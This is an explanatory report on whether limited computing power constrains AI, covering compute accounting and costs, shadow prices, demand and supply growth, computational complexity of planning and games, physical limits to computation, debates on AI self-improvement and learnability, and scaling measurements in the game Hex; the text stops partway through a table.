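# Does limited computing power hold back AI? How to estimate demand, supply and the effect on capability and planning

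## What a compute budget is and how to tell when it binds

Compute, short for computing power, is the amount of computation that someone uses or has available. AI developers use it to train a model, run the model for customers, let the model plan, and try out ideas for the next one. Chips, buildings and electricity limit how much compute anyone can have in a day. A compute budget is the most computation that a problem, a developer or the world can use in a given time.

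The size and cost of a compute budget don't determine whether it holds AI back. A research group with a thousand idle chips and no data left to train on is still paying for computing power, but more of it wouldn't help. A start-up with the same number of chips and a month-long queue of promising experiments is probably limited by its compute budget.

### Counting computation

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition) on numbers with a decimal point. By convention, some operations count as more than one FLOP. Netlib's *Terms*, a glossary from an archive of mathematical software, counts a division as 4 and a logarithm as 8. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. People often confuse the two because "FLOPs" can stand for either, a problem discussed in the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs” – use “FLOP” or “FLOP/s” instead*.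 Multiplying speed by time gives the total number of operations, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day completes 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which researchers call a petaflop/s-day.

Most large AI models run on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The manufacturer states a peak speed for each chip, and real jobs reach only a fraction of it, the utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into money with a formula that amounts to this:

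chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

These estimates assume that Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 in ordinary training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At a utilisation of 0.25, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.12 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 1,000 chips, and would cost about $2.25 million at $2 an hour. Across the full ranges of utilisation and price, the cost varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, nearly a factor of five, even with the number of operations fixed.

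To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers (a coarse format that saves time) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, instead multiplies speed by the number of bits, which gives one H100 a score of about 15,800. The choice of measure rarely matters much, because a chip's peak speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles. It matters more that both measures rely on chips' specifications, and that Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, when some are not yet running in a data centre.

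Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A person reads around 250 words a minute, or about 6 tokens a second, according to *Why we need more compute for inference*, so there is little benefit in a chatbot writing much faster for a human reader. Human reading speed doesn't limit the useful speed of an agent, a model that works through a task by repeatedly prompting itself. Token counts can be used to convert user demand into demand for computing power, but the conversion depends on the model, because a large model needs more operations per token than a small one.

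### Three uses and three budgets

Training compute is used to produce a model, inference compute to run it, and experiment compute to test which methods deserve a full-size run. Outsiders tend to count experiments as training, which hides most of the spending on research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) spending on compute in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The MiniMax figure depends on a guess about one video model, and excluding that model's family lowers it to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

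Inference takes a large part of the remainder. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D and half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, thinks "R&D against serving" is a better division than "training against inference". He has a point, since laboratories also run models as part of their research, for instance to generate synthetic training data.

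The word "budget" causes more trouble, because it can refer to a single problem, a developer or the whole world.

The compute budget for a single problem is whatever someone chooses to allot to it. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a test of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. A full run costs at most 68 × $300 = $20,400, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. If the $300 cap held Astra back, that was because the experimenters chose that limit, not because chips were scarce. The time limit can also bind, since another $300 would not help on a problem where the 72 hours run out first.

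A developer's compute budget is the computing power it can use, which may differ greatly from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre of roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal raised Anthropic's budget and lowered xAI's without changing the world's total supply.

The world's compute budget is all working AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of this total at the end of 2025. A developer can therefore take a larger share and, for some years, grow its compute faster than the world total, so a slowdown in chip production may not affect the leading developers immediately.

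### The shadow price

A constraint binds if loosening it a little would change the result. Economists measure this with the shadow price, the gain from one more unit of a limited resource. McCarl and Spreen (2020) show in *Duality in Linear Programming* that a resource the best plan does not use up has a shadow price of zero.

A team with a fixed number of chip-hours a week might have two uses for them. Answering customers earns $5 per chip-hour, but customers want only 600 chip-hours a week. Experiments are worth $3 per chip-hour, and the staff can supervise at most 700 chip-hours of them. If the team has C chip-hours in total and uses q for customers and e for experiments, it maximises 5q + 3e subject to q + e ≤ C, q ≤ 600 and e ≤ 700. It does best by serving customers first and using what remains for experiments, up to 700 chip-hours.

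| Chip-hours available | Customers | Experiments | Total value | Gain from one more | Loss from one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | $2,500 | $5 | $5 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | $4,200 | $3 | $3 |
| 1,300 | 600 | 700 | $5,100 | $0 | $3 |
| 1,400 | 600 | 700 | $5,100 | $0 | $0 |

At 1,000 chip-hours compute binds, and its shadow price is $3. The best job pays $5 and the average is $4.20, but neither number matters for the next chip-hour, which would go to an experiment. At 1,400 the team has 100 chip-hours to spare and the shadow price is zero, even though it may still be paying rent on every one of them. What limits it now is customers and staff. One more hour of supervised experiments would add $3, and another rack of chips would add nothing. (Put "usable training data" in place of "staff" and the arithmetic is the same.)

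Full utilisation does not prove that more compute would help. In the row for 1,300, every chip is busy and losing one chip-hour costs $3, but gaining one is worth nothing. McCarl and Spreen give a similar example, in which the shadow price of one limit is 0 when the limit is raised and 2 when it is lowered.

A shadow price may not be directly comparable with a market price. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns against always reading it as the most one should pay for another unit, because the values in the plan may already have some costs deducted. If the $3 per chip-hour is left after deducting an ordinary rent of $2, the team could pay up to $5 for an extra chip-hour and still break even.

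Something like the 1,400 row may have happened at OpenAI. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, counting only the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that one reason is that a bigger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI, under market pressure, likely didn't want to wait. This is an outsider's inference. If it is right, time limited that training run more than chip supply did, at a company that was spending billions on compute.

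### Testing for a binding limit

Outsiders cannot observe a laboratory's shadow prices, and insiders may not know them either. Development economists have the same difficulty with countries, and their method carries over well to compute. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, ask when a shortage of skills is what keeps a country poor. They answer that skills bind only if they are scarcer than the other things firms need alongside them. For compute, three tests are the most useful.

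The most direct test of whether compute binds is to add more and see whether output rises, since this comes close to measuring the shadow price itself. Santos and Hani's own material shows how the test can fail. Between 1970 and 2005, schooling in Ghana rose nearly to Mexico's level while income per head stagnated. Thailand added less schooling, and its economy boomed. Years of schooling were a poor measure of skill, and the number of chips delivered may likewise be a poor measure of compute. The test is easy to run on a single problem, since one could give Astra $3,000 per Erdős problem instead of $300, change nothing else, and see whether it solves more. It is much harder to run on a company, because a developer that opens a data centre usually hires people and changes its methods in the same year.

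Rising prices or queues can show that computing power is scarce, but prices are a reliable sign only where sellers let them move. Santos and Hani give the example of subsidised electricity with power cuts, where the tariff is low despite the high real cost of power. AI companies ration in a similar way. Heim says that they currently prefer usage limits to higher prices, and in late March 2026 some heavy users of Claude reported hitting five-hour limits within 20 minutes. Usage limits alone are weak evidence of scarcity, because a customer who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, so a flat monthly fee needs some cap even when chips are plentiful. The rise of roughly 30% in the hourly price of GPUs during 2026 is better evidence, though it does not show which buyers would produce more with extra chips.

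A compute budget can bind at midday and have slack at night, which a daily average would not show. Customers' requests peak while people are awake, whereas training runs around the clock. Anthropic made sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours.

A compute budget binds less tightly when other inputs can replace compute. If engineers can get the same result from fewer operations, or a smaller model answers well enough, the shadow price of compute cannot rise far above the cost of making that change. Attempts to get round a limit are also evidence that it binds, and Santos and Hani include them among their signals. Developers may route easy questions to a smaller model, for example, or those behind the leaders may copy methods that already work and skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu checked their data for such copying, expecting lagging firms to spend a larger share on final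 training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

### When two growing quantities meet

These tests describe the present. To ask when a limit that has room to spare will start to bind, let supply now be S and demand now be D, and let them multiply each year by gS and gD. After t years supply is S × gSᵗ and demand is D × gDᵗ. Set the two equal, divide, and take logarithms:

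S/D = (gD/gS)ᵗ, so t = ln(S/D) / ln(gD/gS)

If supply starts at 100 units and doubles every year, while demand starts at 20 and quadruples, demand catches up after t = ln 5 / ln 2, or about 2.3 years, when both reach 500 units. If demand only triples each year, it takes 4.0 years, and if it grows by a factor of 2.5, it takes 7.2 years. If supply starts out ahead and demand grows no faster than supply, demand never catches up. When the two growth rates are close, a small change in either one greatly changes the result, and growth rates are what forecasters know least well.

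Epoch AI does the same calculation for one group's share of the world's chips, in what it calls a naive illustration. If the two largest independent developers hold 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they reach about 80% within five years. The formula puts them at 100% after 5.6 years, but they would not get there on that path because, well before then, prices would rise, some buyers would drop out, and chipmakers would build more. A crossing time is therefore the latest date by which the trends must change, but it can't be used to predict how they will change.

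Demand and supply must also be measured in the same unit. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, but a chip can deliver more tokens as software and hardware improve. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that supply is now twice demand and that demand grows fivefold a year. Demand would overtake supply in about one year if supply grew at the same rate as raw compute, but in more than eight years if it grew at the same rate as the capacity to run agents.

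To find out where compute binds, this report starts with demand, including how much computation a problem needs as it grows, how much approximation saves, and how an agent plans within a fixed budget. It then covers how much capability extra compute adds, how supply and demand are growing, and whether AI research itself runs short of chips. Forecasts of a slowdown and rules for buying, dividing and capping compute come last because they depend on all of those answers.

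## Estimating how much computation a problem needs as it grows

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the computation a problem needs grows as the problem gets larger. When a delivery firm doubles its number of customers, for example, printing the labels takes twice as much computation, and measuring the distance between every pair of addresses takes about four times as much. Comparing every possible route is infeasible with even a few dozen addresses. People who expect AI to reach a limit that more hardware can't overcome often rely on the theory's theorems, so their case depends on whether the assumptions behind those theorems hold for AI.

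### Size, steps and the worst case

Complexity theory describes each case of a problem by its size, n, which might be the number of cities on a route or the number of squares along the side of a game board. It measures a method by the number of basic steps the method takes on an input of size n. Two inputs of the same size can need very different numbers of steps, so computer scientists usually quote the number for the worst one, which guarantees that no input of that size will need more. Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, can take about n² steps on an unlucky list, while merge sort never needs more than about n × log n. Quicksort is still usually the faster of the two, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

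A number of steps such as n² or n³ is polynomial, meaning that n is raised to a fixed power. In an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ, n is itself the power. Suppose someone must choose which of n parcels to put on a van. Each parcel is either on or off, so there are 2ⁿ possible loads, which is 1,024 for 10 parcels and about a million for 20. A chip that checks 10¹⁵ loads a second would check every load for 50 parcels in about one second, but would need 40 million years for 100 parcels.

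The theory ignores constant factors, so it treats n² and 1,000 × n² as the same rate of growth. This is reasonable for very large inputs but can mislead for small ones. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is faster than one that takes 1,000 × n² steps until n reaches 19.

### What ten times the compute buys

We can use growth rates to calculate how much larger a problem we can solve exactly with more compute. If solving a problem of size n takes nᵏ steps, ten times the compute multiplies the size we can solve by 10^(1/k). If it takes bⁿ steps, ten times the compute adds log 10 ÷ log b to that size, whatever the size was before.

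| Cost | Example | Ten times the compute buys | A million times buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Reading a list | 10 times the size | 1,000,000 times |
| n² | Comparing every pair | 3.2 times the size | 1,000 times |
| n³ | Multiplying two n-by-n tables the schoolbook way | 2.2 times the size | 100 times |
| 2ⁿ | Checking every subset | 3.3 more elements | 20 more |
| 10ⁿ | Looking n steps ahead with ten choices per step | 1 more step | 6 more |
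| n! | Trying every order of n jobs, starting from 20 jobs | No more jobs | 4 more |

The gain is even smaller when each step has more choices. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play can look only about two-thirds of a move further ahead with ten times the compute, counting each player's move separately.

If a problem with n elements takes 2ⁿ operations, each new element doubles the computation needed. Compute is still a binding constraint in the strict sense, since more of it would always help a little, but the gain from each extra operation becomes tiny as n grows.

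### Four classes of problem

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve the worst cases. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. One example is whether a road map has a route shorter than 100 km between two towns.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it may take very long to find out whether a round trip through 500 cities can be shorter than 10,000 km, but checking a proposed trip only requires adding up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true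 or false.

PSPACE limits memory instead of time. A program can reuse memory, so it may run for exponential time within a polynomial amount of memory. It can't run longer than that and still finish, because m bits of memory have only 2ᵐ possible contents, and a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. Every problem in PSPACE therefore belongs to EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

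In the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, each class contains the ones before it. The "complete" problems of a class are its hardest. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so no polynomial-time method can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even, as Bylander (1994) notes in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, from PSPACE. Nearly all researchers expect these classes to differ, but calling an NP-hard problem intractable relies on that expectation.

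### Planning problems

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Bylander studied planning problems written in STRIPS, a simple format from the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS problem lists n conditions, each true or false, such as "the door is open". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. The planner knows the starting state completely, and every action works as described.

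Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. One half of the proof shows that a small amount of memory is enough. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state A to state B, a program tries every state M as a possible midpoint and checks whether half the steps can lead from A to M and the other half from M to B. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so about n halvings suffice and the program holds only about n states in memory at once. For 100 conditions, that is about 10,000 bits, as much as a long paragraph of text. The running time is impractically long, because the program may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ midpoints at each of 100 levels.

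The other half of the proof turns any computation with limited memory into a planning problem by representing each step that a simple computer can take as an action. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Much of the difficulty of planning comes from actions that undo earlier work. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs, needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so even writing down the solution takes exponential time. If actions can make conditions true but never false, no useful plan has more steps than there are conditions, and the problem is in NP. It is still NP-complete, because making one condition true may block a later action that needs it to be false.

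Bylander found polynomial cases, but they are narrow. One allows each action to change only one condition and to require only that certain conditions are true. Allowing two such preconditions and two postconditions per action makes planning PSPACE-complete again. The polynomial case covers a slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks, where a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. Bylander cites others' work showing that finding the shortest plan for the blocks is NP-hard. Anyone estimating how much computation a planning problem needs should therefore first find out whether its actions are reversible and whether the plan has to be the shortest.

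In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state, moves to the next state with known probabilities, and collects rewards. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding the best policy takes polynomial time if the agent always sees which state it is in. If it gets only partial signals, deciding whether a policy can reach a given expected result within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.

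The polynomial result sounds much better than Bylander's because it measures problem size differently. Its n is the number of states, each listed in full, while Bylander's result uses the number of conditions that describe a state. A problem with 100 yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ states, so a method that is polynomial in that number is impractical.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) studied planning with no limit on the number of steps, where the agent can't fully observe the results of its actions. They showed that no program can correctly decide, for every input, whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability, however long the program runs. This result doesn't apply if the agent has a deadline, because a program could then in principle try every plan that fits.

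Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* that deciding who wins from a given position on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete. The proof assumes that boards can be any size and that games can last exponentially long, so it leaves out limits such as the fifty-move rule. Ordinary chess is played on a board of fixed size, so the computation it needs has no growth rate. The theorem is also about perfect play, and chess programs beat every human champion without playing perfectly.

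### Why hardware cannot rescue exhaustive search

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of the H800, completes 3.2 × 10²² in a year. Even if checking each case took only one operation, the chip could check all 2ⁿ cases in that time only for n up to about 75.

Physics limits how far better chips could raise that number. A theorem by Margolus and Levitin, which Lloyd uses in *Computational capacity of the universe*, shows that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies this to one kilogram of matter, counting all of its mass as energy for computing (E = mc²), and arrives at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Such a computer would have a temperature of about a billion degrees.

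Hans Bremermann published a similar bound in the 1960s, usually quoted as c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. That is a quarter of Lloyd's figure, a difference of two in n. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

| Computer | Operations | Cases 2ⁿ, n up to about | Steps ahead, ten choices each, about |
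|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for a year | 3.2 × 10²² | 75 | 22 |
| Colossus 1 for a year, at full speed | 9.5 × 10²⁷ | 93 | 28 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 | 58 |
| The universe to date | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 120 |

Moving from the chip to Lloyd's one-kilogram computer multiplies the speed by more than 10³⁵, but n less than triples. The exact physical limit also makes little difference to n. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds 10³ to 10⁹ times tighter than Lloyd's, which would lower n by only 10 to 30. The same paper considers a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei and performs 10⁴⁰ operations a second, enough for an n of about 158 in a year.

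Quantum computers reduce the exponent, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one case among N in about √N steps, so at best it doubles the n in the table. To handle larger problems, a solver has to skip most of the cases.

### Worst cases and typical cases

In practice, solvers often avoid checking most of the cases. People most often misuse complexity theory by reading a worst-case result as a statement about typical inputs, or about answers that are merely good enough. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method gives the exact answer on every input (assuming that P and NP differ). There may still be a fast method for the inputs that someone actually has, and accepting an answer slightly short of the best may reduce the computation much further.

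Gwern quotes an example from Rintanen's 2012 work on turning planning problems into SAT. One benchmark problem about airport traffic had 13,840 actions and 14,770 state variables, so an exhaustive search would have to cover about 2¹⁴⁷⁷⁰ states. Rintanen's planner found a plan of at most 85 time steps and proved that none exists within 65. The SAT formula for the plan had 1.46 million variables and 141.5 million clauses. Gwern also mentions that researchers have solved a travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 cities, finding the shortest round trip through all of them. The number of possible round trips has more than 386,000 digits.

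Benchmarks of this kind have a lot of structure that a solver can exploit, but some problems have none. Encryption relies on problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, so an average-case argument doesn't help an attacker. Gwern replies that attackers usually avoid the hard problem by stealing keys, planting faulty software or intercepting the computer in the post. This rebuts the claim that strong encryption makes a system secure, but the mathematical problem is still as hard as before.

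For a particular application, running the solver on real inputs of increasing size and timing it is therefore a better guide than the complexity class. If doubling the input size quadruples the running time, the time is growing like n². If adding just one element doubles it, the time is growing like 2ⁿ, and even a large increase in computing power will allow only slightly larger inputs. These measurements hold only for inputs like the ones tested, because a solver that finishes each of a thousand problems in seconds may never finish the next.

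### Does complexity stop AI from improving itself?

The science-fiction writer Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, applies computational complexity to the idea that AI could rapidly design ever better versions of itself. He starts with computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Even its fastest and least accurate methods need computation that grows with the square of the problem's size (N²). If designing minds is also an N² problem, he argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

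The 70% seems to come from dividing √2 by 2. Gwern objects that the figure can't be literally true, because an AI could simply copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with its starting point, where a team of intelligence 1 designs a mind of intelligence 2, because it limits that mind to designing one of intelligence 1.41.

Naam's follow-up post has a more consistent model, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a mind of intelligence 2. If the difficulty grows with the square of the target and the designer's output with its intelligence, then:

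next intelligence = 2 × √(present intelligence)

This gives 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching a limit of 4. If difficulty grows with the cube of the target, the limit is 2.83. If it grows in proportion to the target, intelligence doubles with each generation and has no limit. So far the arithmetic supports Naam, who concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. He bases this on models of this kind that Paul Baumbart, a reader of his blog, had plotted in a spreadsheet.

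Gwern's main objection is that the ceiling depends on every generation having the same amount of compute. Suppose instead that each generation after the first has twice the compute of the one before, and that output is proportional to both compute and intelligence. The same square law then gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, with no ceiling. Naam acknowledges that Baumbart's curves leave out new hardware acquired over time. Whether improvement stalls therefore depends on how fast compute can grow, which an N² law doesn't determine. Nobody has shown that designing minds follows an N² law, or found a unit of intelligence that could be used to measure whether it does.

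Gwern also argues that small gains in the size of problem one can solve can have large effects in the world. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo 94% of the points in a single game and, if one ignores draws, a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Both players face the same exponential growth in lines of play, but a modest advantage in handling it lets Komodo win almost every match. Intelligence capped at four times the original team's could likewise have large effects.

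*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, treats designing an artificial general intelligence as a search for the program that scores highest on some measure of intelligence. It makes a related conjecture, that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the program's length. The post acknowledges that nobody needs the very best program of a given length, which makes the conjecture much weaker as a practical limit.

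### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Naam offers his argument as an analogy. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim an actual theorem, that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with flawless samples of what people do in different situations and a free choice of learning method. A situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, people might show those in a smaller set Bₛ. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some fixed size, such that:

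probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. So the program only has to behave slightly more like a human than random guessing would, and the method may fail most of the time. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that if even this task is intractable, the messier task real engineers face must be at least as hard.

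The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle that Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. A source produces pairs (x, y), where y is a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount, and the task is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on pairs from the source and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. A program that beat a coin toss would point to the first case, and repeated failure would point to the second. The learning method would solve the puzzle quickly, so it can't exist. The paper infers from this that AI systems built in the next few decades can only be "decoys", which go wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive they look.

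The proof's weak point is the source of the data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that the proof needs a method that learns from any source whose samples a computer can generate efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's puzzle without contradiction. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, the moves in human chess games follow the rules of chess, which excludes most of the sources the proof allows.

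To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks do it well. The argument would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. The formula might have only two variables in each clause, a special case that computers solve quickly.

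This objection defeats the proof as it stands. The proof still shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source, but computer scientists have accepted that since the 1980s. The objection also leaves the claim to a lower bound unsupported, because van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier by assuming perfect data but possibly much harder by allowing arbitrary sources. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for learning methods that suit the data, as convolutional networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable.

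In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This argument works well against the claim that no feasible process can create human-level minds, but less well against van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution did not involve learning from recordings of human behaviour. Evolution also had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success does not guarantee that an AI developer could have enough computing power.

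## What approximation and learning save on hard problems

When the best answer to a problem would take too long to find, people usually accept a good one. The compute needed then depends on the standard they set, such as a delivery route within 5% of the shortest, or a chess program that scores half the points against a given opponent. We can fix the standard and measure how the compute required rises as the problem grows, or fix the problem and measure how much the result improves with each tenfold increase in compute.

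A solver can often show that its answer is close to the best one without knowing the best one. If it has found a route of 10,400 km and proved that no route is shorter than 10,000 km, its route is at most 4% longer than the shortest one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recommends judging approximate answers against bounds or known best answers, at least on smaller problems.

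### Heuristics and pruning

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers a search towards promising options. For example, a route planner can use the straight-line distance to the destination as a rough estimate of the remaining driving distance. A*, a widely used search method, adds this estimate to the distance already covered and always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds a shortest route without exploring most roads that lead the wrong way.

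Even an excellent heuristic may not save enough computation. In *How Good Is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) studied heuristics whose error never exceeds a small constant. In several common planning problems, A* still had to examine exponentially many states. In one of these, Gripper, a robot carries balls from one room to another. Since the robot can move n balls in any order, there are about 2ⁿ combinations of balls moved and balls left, and a huge number of them look equally good. A planner that accepts any workable plan can avoid this problem by picking one order and stopping there.

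Language models can now write heuristics. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), a model wrote several candidate heuristics in Python for each type of planning problem, and the researchers kept the one that did best on practice tasks. Planners using the selected heuristics solved more problems than planners using the best general-purpose ones.

Pruning means skipping options that can't change the answer. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then considers another that allows the opponent to win a rook. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. With 35 choices per move, looking eight moves ahead means searching 35⁸ (about 2 × 10¹²) lines of play. If the program always examines the best moves first, alpha-beta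 pruning reduces this to about 3 million. The program can then look twice as far ahead with the same compute, but each further move still multiplies the work by about six.

### Learned evaluation

Chess programs can rarely search to the end of a game, so they estimate who is winning in the positions where the search stops. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a formula written by hand and evaluated over 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used neural networks instead and reached superhuman strength while evaluating orders of magnitude fewer positions, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recounts.

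A good enough evaluation can replace search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to produce 15 billion evaluations of positions and moves, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict them. The transformer plays without looking ahead and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, though it did not fully match Stockfish. The method still relies on search, but Stockfish does the searching once, before training, and the transformer uses what it learned from the results in every later game.

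### Measuring the cost of learning in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how the compute needed for learned play grows with the size of the problem. It used Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The rules are the same on a board of any size.

Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to examine promising lines of play. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first choice, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of the game. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

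Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another to rate them on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead is expected to score about 76% of the points. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set perfect play at zero. His best networks played about evenly with MoHex.

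For each board size, Jones took the highest rating reached with each amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, these ratings roughly follow:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Perfect play corresponds to an Elo of 0, so for a 9×9 board the base-10 logarithm of training compute is (4,400 + 430 × 9) ÷ 510 = 16.2. Training therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Each increase of one in board size adds 430 ÷ 510 = 0.84 to the logarithm, which multiplies the compute by about seven.

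| Board | Ways to fill the squares | Training FLOP for perfect play | Training FLOP for 200 points less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 7.0 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| 7×7 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | 4.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 11×11 (extrapolated) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

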